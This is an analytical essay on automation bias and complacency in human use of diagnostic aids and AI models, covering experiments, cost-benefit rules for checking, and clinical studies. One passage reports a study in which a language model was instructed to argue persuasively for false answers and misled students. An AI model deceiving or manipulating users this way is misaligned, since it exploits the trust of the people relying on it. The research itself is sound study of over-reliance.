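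Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 (43%) followed its wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly, so about 7% got it wrong. This gives a baseline for the commission error, which Skitka's wrong directives did not have. The aid therefore accounts for something like 36 of the 43 percentage points.

The aids were useful the rest of the time. Students with an aid diagnosed nearly all the ordinary faults correctly, while the unaided group averaged 91%. In the block that contained the failure, this works out to about 6.6 correct diagnoses out of 7 with an aid and about 6.4 without. The single failure removed most of the aid's advantage in accuracy, but the aided students were still faster and reported less workload.

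The students' clicks showed little complacency, if complacency means checking less and less. Over the three blocks, students opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not necessary, but they kept opening about 93.5% of the necessary ones. Manzey and colleagues regard this as efficient, which seems right, since the students had learned to skip readings that would not have changed their minds. They checked less thoroughly when checking took more work, completing 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the hardest.

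Students using the aid that carried out repairs took about 21 seconds to deal with a fault, compared with about 28 seconds for students using the other two aids. All three aids gave the same diagnoses, so these students were accepting them sooner. On the hardest faults they usually opened the readings but skipped the interventions. Yet only five of the 14 followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with six and seven in the other groups, and the groups were too small for these differences to be meaningful.

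### Looking without taking it in

Students who caught the aid's wrong diagnosis had opened about as many of the necessary readings as students who missed it. Both groups also spent the same time per reading while the aid was right. When it was wrong, the students who caught the error slowed down sharply, apparently because they had seen something that did not fit, while the others went through the contradictory readings at their normal speed.

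This is good evidence that most of them never noticed the contradiction, because someone who noticed it and decided to trust the aid anyway would probably have hesitated. The researchers compare the effect to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to see something they are looking straight at. They also cite a 2007 study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, who tracked the eyes of airline pilots in a simulator. Some pilots looked at the indicator showing the automation's mode and still made an error about the mode.

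Manzey's group ran the second experiment partly to test this explanation. The clicks and the students' answers about what they had just seen let the researchers separate three sources of commission errors.

| Source of the error | Opened every reading needed? | Could report what the readings showed? |
|---|---|---|
| Not looking | No | At most in part |
| Looking without processing | Yes | No |
| Discounting what was seen | Yes | Yes |

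Not looking at the evidence is ordinary complacency, but in checking a machine's advice instead of watching the machine. Discounting the evidence is a bias in judgment, because the person has taken it in but gives it too little weight. Looking at the evidence without processing it is more like not looking, since in both cases the evidence plays no part in the decision. In the second experiment, only one of the 11 students who made the error had clearly discounted the evidence.

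It is somewhat unclear how to interpret the four students who had looked without processing. Three of them remembered the nitrogen flow as normal when it was low, and a normal flow was what the aid's wrong diagnosis implied. They may have paid the reading no attention and later filled the gap with what the diagnosis had led them to expect. Or they may have glanced at the number and seen what they expected to see, which would be confirmation bias during the glance itself. Manzey and colleagues think confirmation bias unlikely, because the students were well trained and the contradiction was unmistakable. But an expectation can distort a hurried glance even at a clear display, which weakens that argument. The students' answers to a questionnaire completed afterwards cannot show which explanation is right.

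The second experiment also tested whether a long run of correct advice makes people less careful. Some students saw the aid fail after 5 correct diagnoses and others after 20. Among those who had never seen it fail before, 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after the short run and 3 of 22 after the long one. The difference was not statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction from what we would expect if complacency grew with every success. This doesn't fit easily with the 1993 and 1996 experiments, where detection got worse within half an hour, but the tasks were different. In the earlier experiments people had to keep watching for a failure with no alarm to alert them, whereas here an alarm called the students to each fault and gave them an obvious moment to check. The researchers acknowledge that a two-hour session can't show what happens over months of working with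 the same machine.

These experiments answer part of Dekker and Hollnagel's objection. The standard for sufficient checking came from an analysis of the task, not from the error. The experiments could also have refuted the idea that people go wrong because they check too little, and to a large extent they did, since most of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis in the first experiment had checked everything they needed to. Dekker and Hollnagel could still object that "looking without processing" is an inference about a state of mind, but it is based on things that others can measure, namely the time spent on each reading and the answers given immediately afterwards.

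### What attention explains and what it leaves out

Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency and automation bias overlap because people have limited attention and move it towards whatever seems to need it. A supervisor with other work to do moves attention away from the task the machine is handling. Someone using advice moves it away from the evidence behind the advice, either by opening fewer readings or by opening them while thinking about something else. On this account, a pilot who misses a failure that set off no alarm may be making the same mistake as a student who confirms a wrong diagnosis.

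The two problems also resist the same remedies. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that both occur in experts as well as novices, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Manzey's students, for example, received an explicit warning, yet 43% of those with an aid followed the wrong diagnosis. This is what one would expect if inattention is the cause, because a person can accept that she ought to check, open every reading, and still not take in what she sees.

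The account works less well for people who examine the evidence and then defer to the machine. Rosbach's pathologists and Klingbeil's players had already formed their own judgments, so a failure to look does not explain their errors. Manzey and colleagues allow for such cases when they write that the model covers "at least most kinds" of automation bias. It may well cover most errors in cockpits and control rooms, where several tasks compete for attention and the evidence is a gauge that any trained person can read. There is less reason to expect it to cover the errors of a doctor or loan officer who considers one case at a time and whose evidence can be interpreted in more than one way.

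The account also does not establish that moving attention away from the machine was a mistake. Checking a gauge that is almost always normal takes attention from something else. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that an operator who looks at a highly reliable system only occasionally may be looking at it exactly as often as she should.

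## When relying on a machine is a mistake and when it is not

Moray and Inagaki object that missing a machine's failure does not by itself prove an operator was complacent. An operator has limited attention, and a reliable machine seldom fails, so most of her checks on it will find nothing, while the same checks might have found something elsewhere. Her best strategy is therefore to check the reliable machine seldom. Even if she divides her attention as well as anyone could, it will sometimes fail while she is looking at something else, and she may miss the failure. To prove complacency, an investigator also has to show that she checked the machine less often than the best strategy required.

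Suppose an operator can correct a pump fault only in its first two minutes, and her other duties make it best to check the pump every ten minutes. She will catch about one fault in five in time. An investigator who studied one she missed would find that she wasn't watching the pump when it failed, and might well call her complacent, but an alarm on the pump would do more good than a reprimand. Alberdi (2009) notes that people often cite complacency when a radar operator misses a target that the computer did not highlight. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, a discussion of the word's use in accident investigations, quotes Moray and Inagaki's warning that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

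*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies similar reasoning to a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention, so researchers can compare what people did with the strategy that has the lowest penalty. In data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored in a way that carried a higher penalty, which looks like complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient. The model also poses a problem for Moray and Inagaki, because the best strategy in that simulation was the same however reliable the automation was. Whether high reliability justifies less checking depends on the penalties for checks and for failures.

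### A rule for when to check

Let $q$ be the aid's error rate, $d$ the chance that a check finds an error when there is one, $C$ the cost of an error that gets through, and $k$ the cost of a check. Checking saves $qdC$ per case on average, so it pays when

$$qdC > k.$$

Suppose a check costs $5 and finds 80% of an aid's errors, and each uncaught error costs $1,000. If the aid errs in 1% of cases, a check saves an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × $1,000 = $8, so it is worth making. With a better aid that errs in 0.5% of cases, a check saves only $4 on average, which is less than it costs. Checking is worthwhile only if the aid errs in more than 0.625% of cases.

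| Aid's error rate | What the person does | Uncaught errors per 1,000 cases | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Checks every case | 2 | 7 |
| 1% | Checks none | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5% | Checks every case | 1 | 6 |
| 0.5% | Checks none | 5 | 5 |

A user who follows the rule checks the original aid's output and stops checking when the better aid replaces it. Uncaught errors then rise from 2 to 5 per 1,000 cases, while the average cost per case falls from 7 to 5. On these figures the user has not grown careless, because checking another 1,000 cases would have cost 5,000 and prevented four errors that would have cost 4,000 in total. An observer who counted only errors would conclude otherwise.

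The conclusion holds only if the figures are right. If an error costs 2,000, a check of the better aid saves 8, and it is a mistake to stop checking. Gemma Innes-Jones, whose 2012 paper Aerossurance discusses, wants investigators to distinguish people who misjudge a risk from people who judge it correctly and accept it. In the rule, misjudging the risk can mean having the wrong figure for $q$, while accepting it can mean putting a low value on $C$. A team of British track workers who had a near miss in 2015 seem to have misjudged the risk. They had walked back from a site once while trains were running and assumed they could do so again after lunch, but one uneventful walk is almost no evidence that a rare event won't happen.

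People who use AI have the same difficulty, because they have to act on their own estimate of its error rate. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker whose AI succeeds 65% of the time. She may rely on it too much if she thinks the figure is 70%. If she thinks it is 60%, she does more of the work by hand, which prevents some harmful delegation but also loses some of the AI's benefit.

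People have to check many cases to learn that they can safely stop. At the break-even error rate of 0.625%, a check that finds 80% of errors will find one only once in 200 cases on average. A person would need about 600 checks in a row without finding an error to rule out, with 95% confidence, an error rate above break-even. Each check therefore also improves the estimate of $q$, a benefit the rule leaves out. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a model of the time that AI saves, similarly concludes that "Autonomy is earned by checking." *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) includes the benefit of learning from checks in a simulation where people can solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer or verify it. They learn the truth about the AI only by verifying, while unverified use gives them a noisier and overly optimistic impression.

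### Shorter checks, and outputs not worth checking

The rule treats a check as all or nothing, but people can also check for longer or shorter. Suppose each minute of checking costs 1 and finds half of the errors that remain, and an uncaught error still costs 1,000. After $t$ minutes, the average cost per case is

$$t + 1000\,q\,2^{-t}.$$

This is lowest when $q\,2^{-t} = 1/(1000 \ln 2)$, or about 0.14%. The left-hand side is the share of cases in which an error gets through, so about 1.4 errors get through per 1,000 cases for any aid with an error rate above 0.14%. The best check lasts about 2.8 minutes when the aid errs in 1% of cases and 1.8 minutes when it errs in 0.5%, so halving the error rate shortens the check by a minute but does not change the number of uncaught errors.

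*Counting the Bandages* makes the same two predictions: checking time falls in proportion to the logarithm of the error rate, and a better model does not reduce uncaught errors until it is good enough for people to stop checking. Both assume that each minute of checking is equally productive. If errors become easier or harder to find during a check, the number that people miss changes as the model improves. The paper also predicts that persuading people to trust a model more than it deserves will make their work faster but worse, while making its outputs easier to verify will reduce both errors and time.

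There is some evidence that people weigh the effort of checking against the stakes. Participants did so in a 2023 experiment cited in the same paper, and Manzey's students checked a diagnosis less thoroughly when it took more work to verify.

Some outputs are too unreliable to be worth checking. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) considers readers who can trust a result, verify it or ignore it. Suppose a reader gains 20 points from a correct result, loses 1,000 by acting on a wrong one, and uses up 5 by verifying, which always works. Verifying beats ignoring if the result has more than a 25% chance of being right (5/20), and it beats trusting if that chance is less than 99.5% (1 − 5/1,000). The reader should therefore verify over most of the range, but ignore a result whose chance of being right is below 25%.

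Checking also has to be quicker than doing the work. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which concerns AI in regulated firms, suggests that the cost of checking may limit the use of AI more than the frequency of its errors does. If a program copies fields from a form, a person can check them against the form much faster than she could type them, so the program saves time even if she checks every field. If the work is mostly judgment, checking the answer may take nearly as long as reaching it, in which case a program that needs full checking saves little time.

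### When someone else pays for the error

In the examples so far, the person who checks bears the whole cost of an error. If she bears only a share $b$ of it, she gains by checking only when $qdbC > k$. With a share of 10% and the other figures as before, the aid must err in more than 6.25% of cases for her to gain. If it errs in 5%, a check costs her 5 and saves her 4 on average, so she accepts everything without checking. The combined cost to everyone then averages 50 per case, when checking would have reduced it to 15.

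A radiologist may be in this position. Most of the harm from a missed cancer falls on the patient, and it may come to light years later at another hospital, whereas a longer check takes up the radiologist's time that same afternoon. The heavier her workload, the harder that time is to spare. She may know the program's error rate exactly and still check too little for the patient's good. Telling her to be more vigilant would not change how a missed cancer or a longer check affects her. Making her answerable for the result might, and the pilots in the 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues did check the automation more if they felt accountable for how they used it.

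The opposite imbalance is also possible. A doctor who fears being sued over a missed cancer, but faces no penalty for a needless recall, has a reason to check and recall more often than her patients would want.

The overloaded radiologist is still complacent in her checking, because how much checking is enough depends partly on the possible harm to the patient. But Moray and Inagaki's worry about blaming operators applies to her too.

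### Does avoiding complacency mean checking everything?

In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey replied to Moray and Inagaki with an experiment in which 24 people used a diagnostic aid in a simulated process-control task. They compared what people checked with the information needed to verify the aid's diagnosis, a standard Manzey's later experiments also used. People checked too little of that information, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked the least. The researchers concluded that complacency can lead to commission errors but does not always.

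Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey applied the standard in a companion experiment, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. They scored each student by the share of necessary readings the student opened before ordering a repair, and took 0% to mean extreme complacency and 100% to mean none. On the first nine faults, which the aid diagnosed correctly, the 23 students averaged 60%. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it. Those who caught the error had opened 89% of the necessary readings on the earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who missed it.

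This standard defines a complete check but does not establish how often a complete check is worth making. A student who opens half the readings scores 0.5 whether each reading takes a second or an hour. The link between checking less and missing the error also does not refute Moray and Inagaki, who accept that someone who looks less will miss more. To refute them, an experimenter would have to show that the checks people skipped were worth the time and effort.

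In this task, the students may well have checked too little. The aid gave 12 diagnoses in the main session, and one was wrong. If a check finds 80% of errors, checking at that error rate is worthwhile as long as the harm from a wrong repair is more than 15 times the burden of a check. In a spacecraft's life-support system it surely would be, and then full checking is close to the best strategy. The students themselves had less reason to check, because the researchers paid each of them €40 for completing the study and they had two other tasks to keep up with. But the researchers had also warned them to cross-check the aid, so they fell short of their instructions even if they judged correctly how much checking was worthwhile for them.

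The average score also doesn't show how people divided their checks. Verifying some diagnoses fully and accepting the rest can produce the same average as opening 60% of the readings for every fault. If checking every fault fully would take too much effort, the first approach makes sense. The second is harder to defend, because a diagnosis could remain in doubt after most of the work of checking it. For an aid whose errors are rare and do little harm, a score below one may be reasonable.

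### When an imperfect aid is worse than none

An aid can be right most of the time and still do more harm than good. In Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment, 27 commercial pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that only located the ice, and nine had a command display that recommended a response. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) gives stall rates of 30.00% without an aid, 18.08% with accurate information and 88.89% with inaccurate information. The inaccurate information was so harmful partly because a tailplane stall requires nearly the opposite response to a wing stall.

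If the aid is right in a share $r$ of cases, the expected stall rate with it is $18.08r + 88.89(1-r)$. This equals the unaided rate when

$$r = \frac{88.89 - 30.00}{88.89 - 18.08} \approx 0.83.$$

Correct information prevented about 12 stalls per 100 cases and wrong information added about 59, so to prevent as many stalls as it caused, the aid had to be right about five times as often as it was wrong. In the experiment it was right 70% of the time. At that reliability, the expected stall rate is about 39%, and pilots would have been safer without the aid.

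The calculation assumes that only stalls matter and that the cases where the aid was wrong were no harder than the others. It also assumes that pilots would treat wrong information the same way if the aid were more reliable, though they might well trust it more. With so few pilots, 83% is a rough estimate. It also combines the two displays, although the command display, whose errors did more damage, probably had to be more reliable than the status display to prevent as many stalls as it caused. Sarter and Schroeder's own paper, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, adds that wrong information did more harm when the icing was unfamiliar. Bragg and colleagues would still consider commands for emergencies that leave no time for diagnosis, such as a stall, but prefer status displays when a wrong action would do serious harm or the pilot has time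 to think.

It is less clear that the pilots made a mistake by relying on the aid. When the display was wrong, the aircraft's handling gave them some evidence of the error, but they had to interpret it quickly. In a survey of 386 regional-airline pilots, 93% said that visual checks were their main way of detecting ice, although pilots cannot always see the tail. A pilot who could not tell when the aid was wrong would have done best to ignore it throughout, but she would have needed the stall rates to know that.

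In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon proposed a more general threshold. They combined the results of 20 studies of imperfect diagnostic aids and estimated that an aid less than about 70% reliable was worse than none. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the threshold at around 75% and says that people may keep depending on an aid below that level when they would do better to ignore its advice. The icing aid was at the 70% threshold but well below its own break-even point. A 70% threshold suits an aid whose wrong advice does a little over twice as much harm as its right advice does good. For the icing aid, the harm was about five times the good. Wickens and Dixon's figure is therefore useful as an average across tasks, but a buyer can't use it to approve a particular aid.

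### Rejecting good advice

People can also do badly by giving a good aid too little weight. In the experiment that *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* describes, people decided whether a signal was present, with an aid that gave its own judgment and a measure of its certainty. The aid's sensitivity, or $d'$, was 3. This quantity measures how well someone can separate signals from noise, and a $d'$ of 3 allows about 93% correct answers when signals and noise are equally common. If a person and an aid make independent errors, the best way of combining their evidence gives

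$$d'_{\text{team}} = \sqrt{d'^2_{\text{person}} + d'^2_{\text{aid}}}.$$

A person with a $d'$ of 1.5, who would be right about 77% of the time alone, could therefore reach about 95% with this aid. The participants fell far short of this, with results close to those of the least efficient ways of combining evidence that the researchers considered. Pairs of people working together used each other's judgments much better than the participants used the aid. The researchers call the participants' behavior strong disuse of automation.

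People may rely too little on machines because they forgive a machine's errors less readily than a person's. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this algorithm aversion. In their experiments, people chose whether to stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, including errors, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than the person. Rejecting the model because it errs is a mistake, since its errors matter only in comparison with those of the alternative.

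In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people gave more weight to the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person, a tendency the researchers called algorithm appreciation. The preference weakened when the alternative was the participants' own judgment. Experienced forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

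The two findings are compatible. Logg's participants generally had not seen the algorithm fail, whereas many of Dietvorst's had, and people seem more willing to prefer an algorithm's judgment to a stranger's than to their own. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* derives both tendencies from one process of learning through use, without assuming either as a fixed bias. Neither preference is a mistake in itself. Giving an algorithm more weight than a person is right if the algorithm is better at the task.

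Researchers have therefore tried to measure whether people rely on the right advice. Max Schemmer and colleagues define appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference, a definition Raees and Papangelis adopt in their review. Schemmer's team calculates how often people who start with a wrong answer switch to the AI's right one, and how often people who start with a right answer keep it when the AI is wrong. Someone who follows every piece of advice scores 100% on switching and 0% on keeping, so the two measures together distinguish blind obedience from good judgment. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed tested novices, so this research provides much less evidence about how well experts tell good advice from bad.

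These measures still classify each case by its outcome, so they count a person as over-relying whenever she accepts a wrong answer, even if she accepted it because checking was not worth the effort. To show that she made a mistake, a researcher would also have to record how long checking takes and how much harm an error does, then compare the person's results with what she would have achieved by always accepting the advice or always working alone.

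People working with a good AI often do worse than the AI would alone. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. As Peh and colleagues summarise them, people with AI did better on average than people alone, but often worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better. Since 2023, AI has overtaken people at many more tasks, so human involvement probably now lowers accuracy in more of them, unless people have become better at judging when to defer to it.

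Overriding an aid on yes-or-no questions improves accuracy only if the aid is wrong in more than half of the cases the person overrides. Suppose an aid answers 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. A reviewer overrides it 60 times, correcting 20 of its 50 errors and reversing 40 of its correct answers. She has caught 40% of the aid's errors, but the number of correct answers has fallen from 950 to 930.

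Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li reported a similar result in 2018 at firms that had introduced a hiring test but let managers make exceptions to its recommendations. Managers who made more exceptions ended up with worse hires, judged by how long the new workers stayed. In a 2023 study of American bail decisions, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang estimated that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, and they seemed more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked. Banning overrides would have prevented most judges' mistakes, but it would also have prevented this minority from correcting the algorithm.

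Accuracy is also the wrong measure when some errors do much more harm than others. If the reviewer's 20 corrections caught cancers that the aid had missed, and her 40 mistaken reversals brought healthy patients back for another scan, most patients would probably want her to keep overriding the aid.

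## Automation bias with present-day AI systems

The early experiments on automation bias used aids that gave short, fixed messages, such as an engine fire alert that could be checked against gauges on the same screen. Chatbots, by contrast, run on large language models, which are AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text to generate new text. A doctor who describes a patient to a chatbot gets a diagnosis with several paragraphs of reasons, but has no gauges to check it against.

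Language models differ from alarms and checklists in four ways that could change how people rely on them. Their reliability varies from one question to the next. Their wrong answers are as well written as their correct ones. They can generate arguments for an answer that the user doubts. Checking an answer may also take as long as doing the task.

### Reliability that changes with the question

A radiologist who uses one marking program for years can learn that it is weaker on dense breast tissue. A language model answers questions on almost any subject, so nobody can learn its error rate on each one. Users therefore tend to rely on a general impression of its accuracy, which is often too favourable. A study led by Mark Steyvers found that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models' answers, but judge it better when the wording conveys uncertainty (summarised in UC Irvine,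 2025).

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested what happens when people ask a model questions it tends to get wrong. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details too minor to appear in much online text, so that a model would probably invent an answer. The advice consisted of Step 3.5 Flash's own answers, which were wrong almost every time.

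Participants could always decline to answer. In one experiment with 310 people, those without AI declined 44% of questions and those who could consult it declined 3%. Across all the experiments, when no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of questions correctly and people with it 9.2%. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so its advice must have replaced some correct answers as well as leading people to answer questions they would otherwise have skipped. In the experiment that measured confidence, the average was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

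Financial incentives helped a little. When participants gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, they asked for advice slightly less often, and those with AI got 17% of questions right instead of 10%. Paid participants without AI got 33% right. The effect also appeared when the advice came up on the screen automatically. With no money at stake, "I don't know" answers then fell from 35% to 1%.

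The fall in "I don't know" answers may have reflected sensible delegation, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it cannot have, because the advice was usually wrong. The participants didn't know that someone had picked the questions to make the model fail. The payment rule made it worth giving any answer with a better than even chance of being right, and people who had usually found AI reliable could reasonably expect those odds on a question about a film. Several leading models did often answer most of the six questions correctly, though all of them failed on the hardest. The experiments are better evidence that people did not recognise when they had reached one of the AI's weak points. Not knowing the answer themselves might have warned them that the detail was obscure, but it seldom made them doubt the AI.

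### Wrong answers that come with arguments

A language model's wrong answers usually look like its right ones, whereas a faulty gauge may stick or flicker. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes close to such a test.

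In their first experiment, the researchers had 123 students answer 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. The students got about half right. Each student then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that has since been withdrawn. The researchers instructed the model to argue as persuasively as it could for an answer they had assigned. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. The students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The fifth conversation was about a question the student had been unsure of, and the model always disagreed with the student.

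After four conversations in which the model had been right, 95% of students adopted its answer in the fifth. After four in which it had been wrong, 61% still did, compared with about 40% who would have switched because of their initial uncertainty alone. The model argued for the true answer in half of the final conversations, but the students showed little sign of distinguishing true answers from false ones. They accepted 82% of the false answers and 76% of the true ones, a difference small enough to be chance.

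The students learned from the model's record only because someone told them the correct answers. Across the four experiments, people who got this feedback adopted the answers of a consistently right model 67% of the time and those of a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they adopted the right model's answers 38% of the time and the wrong model's 48%, so they were no more likely to follow a model with a perfect record. These percentages are lower than in the first experiment, probably because two of the later ones ended on a question that participants felt sure about. In ordinary use, feedback is often late or missing. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice on a job application and is turned down cannot easily tell whether the advice was the reason.

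In the third experiment, conversations with the model were substantially more persuasive than a bare hint that stated its answer, so argument adds to whatever authority the answer has by itself. In the fourth, people accepted the model's answer 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65% of the time. This doesn't necessarily show a preference for machines, because the model's arguments may have been better than those of the other participants, who served as the human advisers. The model was also persuasive in the first experiment, where the instructions called it only "an advisor".

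These results probably overstate how persuasive an ordinary assistant is, since it isn't instructed to defend falsehoods. But they also suggest that people would have trouble recognising an assistant that was given such an instruction. Students whose adviser had been consistently wrong knew that it made many errors, but they rated honest mistakes and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations.

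### When checking is as hard as the task

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer more to an output when it is harder to verify. Participants in Skitka's simulator could detect a wrong directive by glancing at a gauge, whereas checking a language model's summary of a contract may require reading the contract.

An experiment with 2,784 people shows how much the share of errors people catch can vary with the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed each person ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. A figure "according to the AI" appeared above each table, and the person had to accept or reject it. The researchers had written these suggestions, copying the kinds of error that language models make on the task. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which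 came with a wrong figure.

People caught 82% of the figures with a misspelling or altered digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the figures that broke the rules about what counts as a company's emissions, although those rules were at the bottom of every screen. A person can catch an altered digit by comparing two numbers, but to catch a breach of the rules she has to work out which number is right, which is nearly the whole task.

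The 31% may not reflect deference to the AI. Nobody did the task without AI, so there is no baseline, and the results for one table suggest that most people did not understand the rule. The AI's figure for that table was correct, but recognising this required a similar grasp of the rules, and only 21% of people accepted it. People who were deferring to the AI would have accepted it. If most people did not understand the rule, they could not have caught this kind of error however hard they tried.

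People rejected fewer of the AI's figures when they had to type in the right one themselves. They missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy did not suffer. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. Nor did it matter whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, which suggests that people did not form a lasting impression of the AI from a few cases. Their prior opinions mattered more. Among those who had completed a survey a week or more earlier, people with a favourable view of AI accepted more wrong figures than sceptics did.

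### Whether expertise and training help

Researchers have also tested automation bias in professionals, who know the task and take errors seriously. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

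| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Readers at all levels of experience did almost equally well when the suggestion was right, but more experienced readers did much better when it was wrong. Even the most experienced readers misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The table doesn't show how accurate readers would have been with no suggestion, so part of each group's drop in accuracy may come from losing good advice rather than from being misled by bad advice.

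The same problem affects a randomized trial from 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Its 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. One group received error-free recommendations, while the other group's contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

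This gap is an average over six cases. If it came entirely from the three with planted errors, it was about 28 points on those. The average also includes doctors who never looked at the advice, as NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted it. All the doctors had received training, so the trial cannot show whether training helped, only that it did not make them immune to wrong advice.

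*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice made people significantly less accurate than they were when working alone. Less experienced clinicians may both gain and lose the most from AI. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, an AI's suggested diagnoses improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased answers removed much of that improvement.

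A later trial suggests that doctors may lack information about the particular case more than they lack general caution. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training saw recommendations from a newer version of ChatGPT, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. Because it received both the accuracy figure and the ratings, the trial cannot show which one helped, but only the ratings could help a doctor identify which of the six recommendations to doubt.

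In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) return to their tumour-cell experiment, in which pathologists used a working AI that made its own mistakes. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgment in 7% of aided estimates. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less.

The 7% figure is uncertain because of how the experiment was designed. The experts first made their estimates without AI, then made them again with AI two weeks later. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA tests. Pathologists disagree widely on such estimates, and an expert who said 27% the first time might well say 23% two weeks later even without AI. Some of the 38 harmful changes may be ordinary inconsistency of this kind,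 but we can't tell how many because the experiment had no group that made both estimates without AI.

Rosbach and colleagues also found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did, and they call this anchoring. But weighting two independent estimates equally is usually sensible if they are about equally good, and the researchers note that moving halfway toward such advice is generally rational.

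Soldiers' training might also protect them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a suggestion from an "AI" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The suggestion was equally likely to be right or wrong. In the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the adjusted rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

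Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may account for the difference, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The public had also taken the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets and before most people had used a chatbot.

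The cadets' responses look fairly well calibrated in one respect, because they changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% of rounds) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference.

### Explanations and citations

Having an AI explain its answers does not reliably help people spot its mistakes. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Later medical studies had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations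 made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they were shown, although the explanations contained errors.

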